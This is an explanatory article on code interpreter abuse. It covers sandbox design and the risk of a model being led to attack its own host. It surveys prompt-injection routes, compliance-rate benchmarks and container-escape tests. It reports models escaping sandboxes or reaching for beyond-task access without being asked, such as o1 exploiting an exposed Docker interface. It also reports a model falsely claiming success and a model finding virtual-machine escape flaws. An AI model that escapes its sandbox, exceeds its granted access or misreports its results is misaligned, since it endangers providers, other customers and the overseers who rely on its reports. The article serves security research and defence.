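# Code interpreter abuse: prompting language models to attack their own execution sandbox

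## What a code interpreter is and how it can be turned against its host

A code interpreter is a tool that runs code from a language model and returns the output to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer one. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, on a machine called the host. Interpreter abuse means getting a model to write or run code that attacks its sandbox or host, or that uses the sandbox to attack others. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a suite of security tests from Meta, named the attack and introduced a test for it.

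According to Bhatt and colleagues, interpreters spread because models of that period were poor at arithmetic and symbolic reasoning but could write a short program to do the work. Interpreters are now also used to parse files, draw charts, run simulations, and crop or enlarge images.

### From question to answer

Suppose a shop owner uploads a spreadsheet of last year's sales and asks which month was the best.

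1. The application sends the model the question, the file and a description of the interpreter.
2. The model decides that code would help, and writes a short Python program that loads the spreadsheet and adds up the sales for each month.
3. The sandbox runs the program.
4. The printed output, any error messages and a signal of success or failure go back to the model, which either answers the shop owner or writes another program.

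The last step makes this a loop. If a column of numbers contains "n/a", the first program may crash. The model then reads the error message and corrects its code. According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation, a model can keep rewriting and rerunning a failed program until it works. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on such systems, calls this cycle "Think-Code-Execute-Observe".

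Nobody has to read the code before it runs. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documentation explains that the company's servers execute every command within the same request, so the developer who built the application never handles the code. The output returns to the model's context as text, alongside the user's question, and can influence what the model writes next. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code run the same loop for much longer, often on a developer's own computer, with access to that developer's files and accounts.

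### What the sandbox protects

A hosted interpreter runs programs for many unrelated users on shared hardware. gVisor (2019), an open-source sandbox that began at Google, is designed to stop an untrusted program from attacking or spying on the host's operating system or other programs there. Where several customers share a machine, a failure can expose one customer's data to another. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same concerns for the chat service claude.ai, where the company needs to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers separated from each other.

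Credentials, such as the passwords, keys and access tokens that open other systems, also need protection. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published by NVIDIA's security testers in January 2026, warns that sandboxed programs often inherit these secrets from the host even when the task does not need them. The surest remedy is to keep credentials out of the sandbox. Anthropic argues that no user, model or outsider can then take them from there.

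Anthropic's hosted tool has no internet connection, but a coding agent usually needs some network access, if only to download software. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with free network access could send out any key it can read, and an agent with free access to files could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

### Containers and virtual machines

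How well a sandbox does this job depends largely on what lies between the program and the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Programs use system calls to have the kernel do things such as open a file or start a process. A container separates its processes from the host's but shares the host's kernel, which gives each container a restricted view of the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on imitation hardware provided by a layer of software called the hypervisor. The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, notes that many organisations run containers inside virtual machines.

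Hostile code in a container makes its system calls to the host's kernel, so one exploitable flaw there may give the attacker control of the whole machine. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the attacker control of only the guest kernel. Reaching the host takes another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the host software that emulates devices. gVisor's *Security Model* describes a design somewhere in between, in which gVisor intercepts the program's system calls and handles them with its own reimplementation of the kernel's interface, so the program never calls the host's kernel directly.

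Opinions differ on how gVisor compares with a virtual machine. NVIDIA considers gVisor's guarantees different and potentially weaker. Anthropic rates both "excellent" if the operator sets them up correctly, and says the strength of ordinary containers depends on their setup. gVisor's developers, who have a stake in the comparison, caution that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer. None of the three treats a plain container as equal to gVisor or a virtual machine.

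Plain containers are nevertheless common. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that the largest providers typically use gVisor or microVMs (small, fast virtual machines), whereas much open-source agent software and local tooling uses standard containers built with Docker, a widely used container program. Product labels are a poor guide to which is used. The "container" in OpenAI's documentation is "a fully sandboxed virtual machine", and the one behind claude.ai is a gVisor sandbox.

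### Who can attack

The obvious attacker is the user. Bhatt and colleagues consider an untrusted customer who types a malicious request to try to reach the underlying operating system or use the interpreter to attack other systems. On a hosted service, this customer has something to gain because the host belongs to the provider and the neighbouring data belongs to other customers.

On a developer's own laptop, the likelier attacker is a third party whose text the model reads, since the user has little reason to attack the host. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and it uses instructions that override the model's intended ones. It is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when someone hides them in material such as a web page, a spreadsheet or a code repository. NVIDIA calls indirect injection the primary threat to coding agents. *CARI* (2026) showed that hostile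 text in a program's output can also steer coding agents into harmful actions. The attack worked at least once in fifteen tries for every combination of model, programming language and attack goal tested. Ba and colleagues also consider attackers who can forge the conversation history or alter the developer's standing instructions, though that requires deeper access.

A third party can attack through an honest user by persuading them to paste in a malicious prompt, as an Anthropic researcher did to a colleague in an internal exercise. The prompt then reaches the model looking like any other request from that user.

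All these attackers have the unusual advantage of being able to run code on someone else's machine from the start, while an ordinary intruder has to work to get that far. Marchand and colleagues note that the operator grants code execution by design, so the open question is whether the attacker can get out of the sandbox. Defenders also can't treat an unknown program as a warning sign, as they would on most servers, because the interpreter exists to run unknown programs.

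### What attackers ask for

Bhatt and colleagues found no standard industry classification that fit, so they created five categories. The last column of the table below follows from the category definitions.

| Category | What the code does | Does it need an escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Container escape | Reads, changes or runs something on the host from inside the container | It is the escape |
| Privilege escalation | Gains the rights of a more powerful user | No, though it may prepare one |
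| Reflected attacks | Sends malicious requests or data from the sandbox to other systems | No |
| Post-exploitation | Keeps a malicious process alive after a logout or restart, or pursues the attacker's further aims once inside | No |
| Social engineering | Sends deceptive messages to people, or tampers with a system to help deceive them | No |

Privilege escalation inside a container does not by itself give a model access to the host, though it does open more routes there. In most of their escape tests, Marchand and colleagues gave the model root, the account with full rights, within the container from the start, and the model still had to find a way out.

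Several of these attacks do harm without breaching the sandbox. Bhatt and colleagues note that reflected attacks and social engineering can rely on functions the sandbox offers for legitimate reasons, such as sending a web request. The victim then sees traffic from the provider's address instead of the attacker's. As an example of post-exploitation, Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes a background process that stays in the sandbox, watches for documents the user uploads later and replaces their links with phishing links. The user then brings those links out of the sandbox by downloading the altered file. Because the victim is the user, this attack best suits a third party.

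The harm an attacker can do therefore depends largely on the sandbox's network access. Without a connection, a scan can't reach someone else's servers and a phishing program can't send messages, although the attacker can still copy the program out and run it elsewhere. The risk of a partial connection is harder to judge. Anthropic describes a flaw that outsiders reported in Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant that ran inside a virtual machine and could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, even though the virtual machine worked as designed.

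Resource exhaustion, which means using up processor time, memory or disk until the service slows or fails, also belongs on the list. Bhatt and colleagues mention it when they introduce the threat and again when they report their results, but none of their categories covers it. It doesn't require escaping the sandbox either, because any program running inside it uses the host's resources. gVisor relies on the host to limit that use. Anthropic's hosted tool limits each container to one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk, and cuts off any call that runs too long. Such limits are probably a better defence than having the model refuse, because code for a legitimate simulation can look much like code written to exhaust the processor.

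### Two conditions for harm

For any of these attacks to succeed, the model must comply, and the code must then achieve something that the sandbox fails to stop. As a formula:

P(harm) = P(model complies) × P(code succeeds, given that the model complied)

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, argues that a successful injection gains the attacker nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action, while even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing constrains it. The rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, applied the same distinction between model and system to entries against coding agents. Rashidi reports that they excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) unless the result crossed a security boundary.

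The two factors respond differently to repeated attempts. If a model complies with a malicious request one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can close an abusive account, but repetition still helps the attacker. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. Repeated attempts do not gradually weaken a sound sandbox, which can withstand any number of them and then fail completely once someone finds a flaw.

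Bhatt and colleagues found that the models they tested complied with 35% of malicious requests on average, so they treat a hardened sandbox as the first defense and refusal as the second. They see refusal as most useful against reflected attacks and social engineering, which even a perfect sandbox would not prevent.

### Escapes that nobody asked for

Interpreter abuse involves an attacker, but an agent may also leave its sandbox while doing an ordinary task. Anthropic has seen Claude models do this to finish their work, and classes it as model misbehaviour rather than misuse by users or an attack by outsiders. Marchand and colleagues describe an earlier case, from 2024, in which OpenAI's o1 model was given a hacking exercise that did not include hacking the machine running the test. o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured Docker control interface exposed on that machine, and used it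 to start containers and read protected files.

The code in such a case can be identical to an attacker's, and the sandbox must contain it in the same way. The first condition changes because there is no malicious request for the model to refuse or for a filter on user input to catch.

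## How often models agree to attack their own sandbox

The first condition for harm is that the model complies with a malicious request. Researchers measure this with the compliance rate, the share of such requests that a model carries out or writes code for. Bhatt and colleagues published compliance rates for interpreter abuse in April 2024. Few results have appeared since, and Meta has published two rates for the same model that differ by a factor of ten.

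### How the test works

The test has 500 prompts, 100 for each of the five categories. In one example, the user asks the model to write and run a program that formats the host's hard drive.

1. A script sends the prompts one at a time to the model under test, which answers each of them once.
2. A judge model, meaning a second language model, reads each answer and decides whether the first model complied or refused.
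3. The script calculates a compliance rate for each category. If the judge finds that 30 of the 100 container-escape answers complied, the rate for container escape is 30%.

The test never runs the code that models write. The model has no interpreter and is only told that its code is meant for one. Bhatt and colleagues explain that running live attack code would be a security risk, and that a test without an interpreter is more portable and cheaper. The drawback is that the rate covers only the first of the two conditions for harm, so an answer with a broken exploit counts the same as an answer with a working one.

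Whether a model agrees to attack its sandbox still matters when the sandbox is good. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), the next version of Meta's suite, points out that refusals slow an attacker down and can alert a provider's security staff to an attack in progress.

### Results from 2024

The 35% average from Bhatt and colleagues covers models from the Llama, Code Llama and GPT families, with individual models ranging from 13% to 47%. In a separate test, compliance with requests for help with cyberattacks in general averaged 28%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Bhatt and colleagues also warned that the comparison between models was uneven, because a closed service such as GPT-4 may include extra safeguards that a downloaded model lacks.

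The paper's introduction gives the range of 13% to 47% for interpreter abuse, but its conclusion gives the same range for prompt injection. The abstract gives 26% to 41% for prompt injection, and Meta's web summary of the paper gives 25% to 50%. The conclusion probably contains a copying error, since its range contradicts the abstract and matches the interpreter figures exactly.

In July 2024, Wan and colleagues ran the same prompts on newer models and reported far lower rates. Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, produced malicious code 1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Llama ran without a guard model (a separate classifier that screens requests, responses or both), while GPT-4 Turbo had OpenAI's safeguards.

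Llama complied with five of the 500 prompts (1%) and GPT-4 Turbo with four (0.8%), with one answer per prompt. A difference of one answer is no evidence that either model is safer, although Wan and colleagues concluded that the Llama 3 models were more susceptible than their peers. If the prompts are a random sample of possible requests, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.4% to 2.3% for Llama and 0.3% to 2.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

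### Two rates for one model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report from the same month, gives a higher rate for Llama 3 405B. The model complied with 10.4% of the prompts in the interpreter abuse test, and the smaller Llama 3 70B complied with 3.8%. On 500 prompts, 10.4% is 52 compliant answers, compared with the five that Wan and colleagues' figure implies. The interval around 10.4% runs from about 8.0% to 13.4%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

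Neither paper explains the difference. Meta's teams may have tested different versions of the model, or used different settings or judges. They may also have counted different answers as compliant, but this is a guess, since neither paper spells out that choice. Bhatt and colleagues describe a judge that chooses between "compliant" and "refusing", but in Meta's documentation for the test, the judge sorts answers into extremely malicious, potentially malicious and non-malicious. Counting only the extremely malicious answers as compliant would give a lower rate than counting both malicious groups.

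The same uncertainty makes it hard to tell how much models improved during 2024. In April, Bhatt and colleagues tested models including Llama 3 70B, and none scored below 13%. By July, Meta reported 3.8% for a Llama 3 model of that size. Meta had released a new version in between, so better safety training may explain some or all of the drop, but a change in scoring could have had a similar effect.

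### The Inspect version and later results

Anyone repeating the test today may well use the version in Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations built on the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. The Inspect documentation describes several differences from Meta's version:

- Inspect puts each prompt to the model four times by default.
- The default judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The example command in Meta's documentation uses the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.
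- The judge assesses whether an answer is potentially malicious and whether it is extremely malicious.
- The score is a simple average over all the test cases, whereas Meta's version reports a percentage for each type of attack.

Asking four times gives a steadier average, but models with the same average can differ in ways that matter to an attacker. A model that scores 25% might always comply with a quarter of the prompts and never with the rest, or it might comply with each prompt one time in four. In the second case, an attacker using any one of the prompts would have about a 68% chance of success within four independent tries.

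On 27 January 2026, Inspect's maintainers removed duplicate prompts from the interpreter test. The duplicates had given some requests extra weight in the average, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. Inspect's version is based on Meta's, which suggests that Meta's original 500 prompts contained the same duplicates. If so, Meta's results cover fewer than 500 distinct requests, and the intervals calculated above are somewhat too narrow.

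Raj (2025) later reported a rate of 31.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, in *AVID-2025-R0016*, an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities. Raj ran the Inspect version in May 2025, before the duplicates were removed.

| Model | Source | Compliance rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Wan and colleagues | 1% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
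| GPT-4 Turbo | Wan and colleagues | 0.8% | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| Llama 3 405B | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 10.4% | 8.0% to 13.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3.8% | 2.4% to 5.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Raj | 31.1% | 27.8% to 34.4% |

The eightfold difference between the last two rows is weak evidence that Meta's 70B model became more compliant between versions, because the scoring method, the number of attempts and probably the judge also changed.

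Nobody appears to have published how often any model released in 2025 or 2026 complies with these prompts. Meta tried to collect results, and the announcement of a CyberSecEval 2 leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, invited developers to submit their own results. The announcement gave no compliance rates for interpreter abuse.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen sets of prompts that ask models for malicious code. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and differ in how their creators wrote the requests, defined the categories and labelled the answers. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different sets measure different things, even for the same model. Results from other tests therefore cannot simply replace the missing data on sandbox attacks.

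A model's refusals in ordinary conversation are also a poor guide to whether it will agree to attack its sandbox. In their own unpublished benchmark, Young and Moody found that thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but complied more often with matching requests for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

### What the prompts ask for

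Some of the prompts contradict themselves. Bhatt and colleagues print a sample privilege escalation prompt that requests code to escape the sandbox and write to a protected system file, but also requires the code to contain nothing harmful. If a model responds with a harmless program, a judge could reasonably call the answer either compliant or a refusal. The same prompt calls for the escape to be done "with using any banned functions", presumably a mistake for "without". The sample for post-exploitation ends with a stray "(80 points)", as if it came from an exam. Young and Moody describe the prompts in Meta's suite as a mix of templates and text from language models, which may explain such errors.

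Of the 500 prompts, 200 involve reflected attacks or social engineering, which target other systems and people rather than the model's own host. A model that agreed to all 200 and refused the rest would score 40%, above the 2024 average, without agreeing to attack its own sandbox. The overall rate is therefore better read as willingness to write several kinds of attack code. Providers worried about their own machines will find the rates for container escape and privilege escalation more useful.

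Compliance also helps an attacker more in some categories than in others. An escape has to exploit a flaw in a particular sandbox, but the sample prompt for container escape does not name the sandbox software or its version, so any exploit the model writes is a guess and will usually fail. A phishing program can work without those details.

A low rate may mean that a model refuses too much. A model that refused every request involving code would score 0% and be useless as a programming assistant. To account for this, Bhatt and colleagues proposed measuring the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. Several of the models they tested had rates below 15%, but Code Llama 70B refused 70% of the harmless requests. Those requests covered cybersecurity in general and served as a check on the separate cyberattack test. The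 interpreter test has no matching set of harmless requests, such as heavy simulations or questions about which files a program can read. Its results therefore don't show whether a model with a low rate recognises attacks or refuses anything resembling them.

The test may also understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Wan and colleagues note that it uses single prompts, with no jailbreaks and no follow-up after a refusal. In MalwareBench, one of the sets in Young and Moody's review, 29 models refused an average of 61% of plain requests for malicious code, but only 40% when jailbreaks were added. Splitting a malicious task into innocent-looking steps over several messages can work even better. In MOCHA, another of the thirteen sets, this lowered one model's refusal rate by 54 percentage points.

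Giving the model real tools may also make attacks more likely to succeed. Young and Moody cite JAWS-Bench, a test that runs the code, in which attacks succeeded about 1.6 times as often when models worked as agents as when the same models answered plain prompts. None of these tests used Meta's interpreter prompts, so we can't use their figures to correct Meta's rates. But all three suggest that an attacker who does more than ask once will get more compliance.

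### How reliable the judge is

Every compliance rate in this test depends on the judge model's verdicts, and a judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss compliant answers, and it can flag refusals as compliant. If *c* is the true compliance rate, *s* the share of compliant answers the judge catches and *f* the share of refusals it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

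Suppose a judge catches 90% of compliant answers and wrongly flags 5% of refusals. If the true compliance rate were 35%, the measured rate would also be about 35%, because the missed answers and wrongly flagged refusals would nearly cancel. If the true rate were 1%, the measured rate would be about 6%, and most of the flagged answers would be refusals. The low rates from July 2024 are therefore much more sensitive to the judge's errors than the higher ones from April. Wrongly flagging about one refusal in ten would be enough to raise Wan and colleagues' 1% for Llama 3 405B to the 10.4% in Meta's technical report.

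The usual check is to have several people or models label the same answers and see how often they agree. Simple agreement can mislead when compliance is rare. Two judges who each flagged 1% of answers at random would agree about 98% of the time, almost always because neither had flagged anything. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement among several raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

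The two random judges would have a kappa of about zero, while perfect agreement gives a kappa of one. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen sets, including Meta's, came with a statistic of this kind for its refusal labels. Their review has mistakes, such as misnaming three of the five interpreter abuse categories, but they do not affect this finding. Sets that take their labels from running the code or from databases of malicious websites have less need of such a statistic, but Meta's interpreter test does neither.

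The best available evidence on judges comes from MalwareBench, for which three experts labeled 300 responses that several judge models also labeled. Young and Moody report that GPT-4o matched the experts about 80% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B about 69%, and GPT-4o mini, Inspect's default judge, about 67%. The task was harder than deciding whether a model complied, since the judges also had to grade the quality of the malicious code on four levels. With the levels merged into two groups, GPT-4o's agreement rose to about 90%. GPT-4o mini would probably also do better on a simpler question, but if models complied only 1% of the time, even a 10% error rate would produce far more wrong labels than there were compliant responses.

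Meta's researchers acknowledge that judge models can be unreliable. In a separate test of phishing conversations, Wan and colleagues found that a judge's scores correlated strongly with those of four people (r = 0.89). In their test of autonomous hacking, however, a judge produced false positives. They describe no human check of the interpreter verdicts, and suggest that future versions combine the verdicts of several judge models.

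Young and Moody also recommend using a panel of judges from different companies and publishing its kappa. They have a stake in this advice because they released a five-model panel, but they have not yet applied it to Meta's interpreter prompts. People would also need to check a panel's judgments, since models can agree with one another and still be wrong.

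## What happens when the code is run

Meta's test examines only the model's answer, but a few later tests run the code and check the result. In July 2026, Rashidi counted only six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks for coding agents.

### Damage inside the container

In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,050 risky requests, gave them to agents running in Docker containers, and used scripts to check what the agents had done. The requests cover 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file, stopping a process or running a program with weak encryption. Each request takes one of three forms: the code itself, a one-sentence summary, or a step-by-step description in plain words. If the task was to delete a file, for example, a script checked whether the file was gone from the container. The scripts recorded each result as a refusal, a failed attempt or a success, so the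 execution test needed no judge model.

The 19 agents, built on models such as GPT-4 and Code Llama, refused requests to attack the operating system and files more often than requests to run buggy code. They also refused requests less often when these were written in plain language rather than code. These results are historical, since newer models have replaced the ones tested.

The finding about buggy code is weak evidence about interpreter abuse, because a program with weak encryption or a missing default case does no harm to the sandbox, and someone who asks an agent to run one may be debugging it. Success in the other scenarios doesn't necessarily mean harm either. Deleting the password file of a disposable container hurts nobody, although the same command on a developer's laptop could do damage. Guo and colleagues measured how often agents carry out a risky action, not how often they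 escape the sandbox.

A second part of RedCode asked models to write malware, and they scored higher when they could run code. DeepSeek-Coder scored 49.4% for complete, working programs when it answered once, and 79.4% when it could compile its program and revise it. GPT-4o rose only from 69.4% to 72.5%. The agents could also see the judge model's score and comments while they revised, so some of the gain may come from that feedback.

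### Using up the provider's resources

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tests only resource exhaustion, which Meta's five categories leave out. Chua sent 1,260 prompts targeting processor time, memory or disk to seven OpenAI and Google models with hosted interpreters. Sixty prompts are "direct". The other 1,200 combine 60 different tasks with 20 cover stories, such as a claim that the user is tuning a system's automatic scaling. A judge model, GPT-4.1, sorted the results into six outcomes: the model refused, offered a safer alternative, asked for clarification, wrote code that fell short of the task, completed the task, or ran out of time.

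| Model | Refused | Completed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

Chua's description of the 70.2% for o4-mini as severe susceptibility seems too strong, because by Chua's own account the prompts stay within the usual limits of a hosted interpreter, such as one or two gigabytes of memory. One prompt is a request to create a million small data objects and report their memory use, which is a heavy but plausible job. A provider that sells computing time within fixed limits has little reason to object when a customer uses it.

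The timeouts are just as ambiguous. Google documents a 30-second limit on its interpreter, so the high figures for Gemini probably reflect that limit. The test also had its own cut-off, which Chua gives as five minutes in one place and three in another. Slower service for other customers would be evidence of an actual attack, but Chua did not measure it.

Chua also concludes that cover stories make models less likely to refuse, but the results differ by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 13% of direct prompts and about 4% of disguised ones, which fits the claim. o4-mini did the opposite, refusing 7.4% of disguised prompts and at most one of the 60 direct ones. Chua also presents as a general result that 29.3% of disguised prompts timed out, compared with 6.7% of direct ones, but these figures match only the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct prompts timed out more often than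 disguised ones. The two groups of prompts also contain different tasks, so the test can't separate the effect of the cover story from the effect of the task. The paper's example of a "direct" prompt, which has the model encode and decode random data for a minute or two, doesn't mention any harmful purpose.

### How the attack reaches the model

In February 2026, Ba and colleagues reused RedCode's 25 scenarios to compare ways of delivering an attack. Their benchmark, CIBER, has four routes:

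- The user types the malicious request.
- The attacker tampers with a program's output, or with the code itself.
- The attacker forges a conversation history in which the assistant obeyed a malicious request and received praise for it.
- The attacker adds a rule to the developer's standing instructions, which a trigger phrase then activates.

Ba and colleagues tested six models in two open-source agents, in a total of 57,000 runs. OpenInterpreter passes the model's code straight to the computer's terminal. OpenCodeInterpreter first scans the code for forbidden operations, then runs it in a sandbox. Scripts inspected the container afterwards, as in RedCode. An agent can say it is unable to help but run the code anyway, and a judge that reads only the reply would miss this.

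Attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time when the request described the code step by step, 55.6% when it was a plain instruction and 48.4% when it contained the code. Ba and colleagues argue that a description hides malicious logic from both the model and any filter that looks for suspicious code. Agents refused 8.4% of descriptions and 14.0% of requests containing code, so refusals account for only 5.6 points of the 14.1-point gap in success between the two. The rest must come from code that a filter blocked or that didn't work. Guo and colleagues, who found a similar pattern between descriptions and summaries, suggested instead that detailed instructions help an agent get the program right.

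Ba and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in both agent designs to compare them. The table shows success rates for plain instructions, and the last column gives the average over all seven combinations of model and agent.

| Route | GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenInterpreter | GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenCodeInterpreter | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged history | 87.1% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| Tampered output or code | 69.6% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
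| Typed by the user | 67.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Trigger in standing instructions | 28.5% | 38.0% | 20.3% |
| Average | 63.2% | 60.0% | 56.3% |

Ba and colleagues conclude that a secure design provides a "safety floor". Their evidence is mostly the 20-point drop for forged histories. Over all four routes, the safer design gains only about three points, and it does worse on two of them. In one of those two comparisons, the systems were tested differently. The test replaced the model's code with the attacker's in OpenCodeInterpreter, so the model could not refuse, whereas in OpenInterpreter the model read the tampered output and then had to write the malicious code itself.

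The low average for triggers is also misleading. OpenCodeInterpreter's own small models activated the hidden rule in at most 7.6% of runs, apparently because they could not follow it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, running in the same agent, activated it in 65.9%.

More capable models were not consistently safer. In OpenInterpreter, attacks succeeded more often overall against GPT-4o (69.3%) than against GPT-3.5 Turbo (63.2%), which Ba and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's stronger tendency to follow instructions. But the whole difference comes from the trigger attack. On the other three routes, the average success rate was slightly lower for GPT-4o (72.7%) than for GPT-3.5 Turbo (74.7%). GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, had the lowest overall attack success rate (48.0%) and the highest refusal rate (22.5%).

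These results give a rough estimate of how often the code succeeds once the model has complied, which is the second condition for harm. On average, agents refused 11.3% of plain-language attacks, 56.3% succeeded, and about a third failed even though the agent did not refuse. So about 63% of the attacks that agents did not refuse succeeded. This figure applies only to actions inside a test container, and it includes scenarios in which "success" means running a buggy program.

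### Getting out of the container

SandboxEscapeBench, the test that Marchand and colleagues released in March 2026, sets a harder goal. The model must read a file on the host from inside a container. It works like this:

1. The researchers start a virtual machine and put a file with a secret string on it. This machine plays the part of the host.
2. They start a container inside it and plant one known weakness.
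3. The model gets a command line in the container and the goal of escaping, without being told what the weakness is.
4. The run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact string.

A model that escapes the sandbox is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't reach the researchers' own systems. The exact string matters because some models misreport whether they succeeded. According to a judge model that read a sample of failed runs, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of them.

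The 18 tasks cover misconfiguration, excess privilege, and unpatched flaws in the kernel or in the software that starts and manages containers. A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, where 1 means under ten minutes and 5 means one to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently and largely agreed.

Nine models made five attempts at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded 40% of the time at difficulty 3 and never at 4 or 5. Opus 4.5's rates imply that it escaped in all 30 of its runs on the six easiest tasks. Smaller models did much worse overall, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping in 18% of runs and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

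An attempt often cost about a dollar, and success rose steadily as the budget grew. An attacker can therefore improve the odds by paying for longer attempts or more of them. Finding the weakness was part of the difficulty. When the researchers named it in a hint, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, though GPT-5 hardly improved.

Models also escaped in four ways the researchers had not intended. Two used the virtual machine's default login credentials, and two used a kernel flaw other than the planted one. The researchers closed these routes, but their experience suggests that an operator can easily leave one open. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, where most of the team works, notes that every successful escape in this first round used a publicly known weakness.

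The results were out of date within two months, when Marchand and colleagues tested newer models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once in five attempts. Its success rate was 84%, with 14 failures in 90 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed 30 to 32 runs. The newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the earlier budget, so the improvement reflects more computation as well as better models.

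In longer runs, models also failed in a new way, by breaking their own sandbox during the attack so that they could no longer run commands. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs and in between 47% and 65% of the other three models' failures. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in a real system, it would attract attention and end the attack. A crash could still harm a provider, however. In some runs the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel. If that machine had been a real host full of containers, every customer on it would have lost service.

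### Refusals in the escape test

Six of the nine models in the first round started on every task. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first response, GPT-5-nano refused 2 of 18 and GPT-5-mini refused 1 of 17. The instructions presented the work as authorised security research, so these figures probably understate how often the models would refuse an openly malicious request, though an attacker could make the same claim.

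Refusals were more common once the work was under way. A search of the transcripts found refusal language in about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs, 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 38% of GPT-5-mini's, often as a demand for proof of authorisation. Some of these models still finished the task. The Claude models almost never objected. A test based only on the first response, like Meta's, would miss most of this behaviour.

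Refusals also make it harder to compare the models' skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its runs, far below the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues speculate that newer training weakened its abilities as an agent. Reluctance is at least as likely an explanation, since GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and the researchers attribute many of the GPT models' failures to refusals. Its score measures how often it escaped under these instructions, and it might escape more often if it faced a persuasive attacker or had weaker safeguards.

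### Beyond planted weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench tests how well models can escape a container when told to. The researchers planted every weakness, ran no monitoring and did not require stealth. They warn against treating the scores as the likelihood of a break-in on a defended system. They also left out attacks on the hypervisor, so a high score is not direct evidence that a model can escape a virtual machine.

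In a later experiment, a model did attack a virtual machine that had no planted weakness. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how a researcher there told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model then in preview, to escape the virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox. It escaped three times. The first time, it used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After he installed every update, it used public flaws that either had fixes that had not yet reached the packaged software or had not been classified as security problems. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and the model found several previously unknown flaws.

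This is stronger evidence about real systems than any of the benchmarks, but it comes from one machine and includes no success rate. The conditions also favored the model. According to CyberInsider, it could download software, read source code and build its own tools, and it worked for hours. An attacker would have far fewer resources and much less time in a hosted interpreter with no internet connection and a short time limit. The result also doesn't show how well gVisor or a stripped-down microVM would have resisted the attack.

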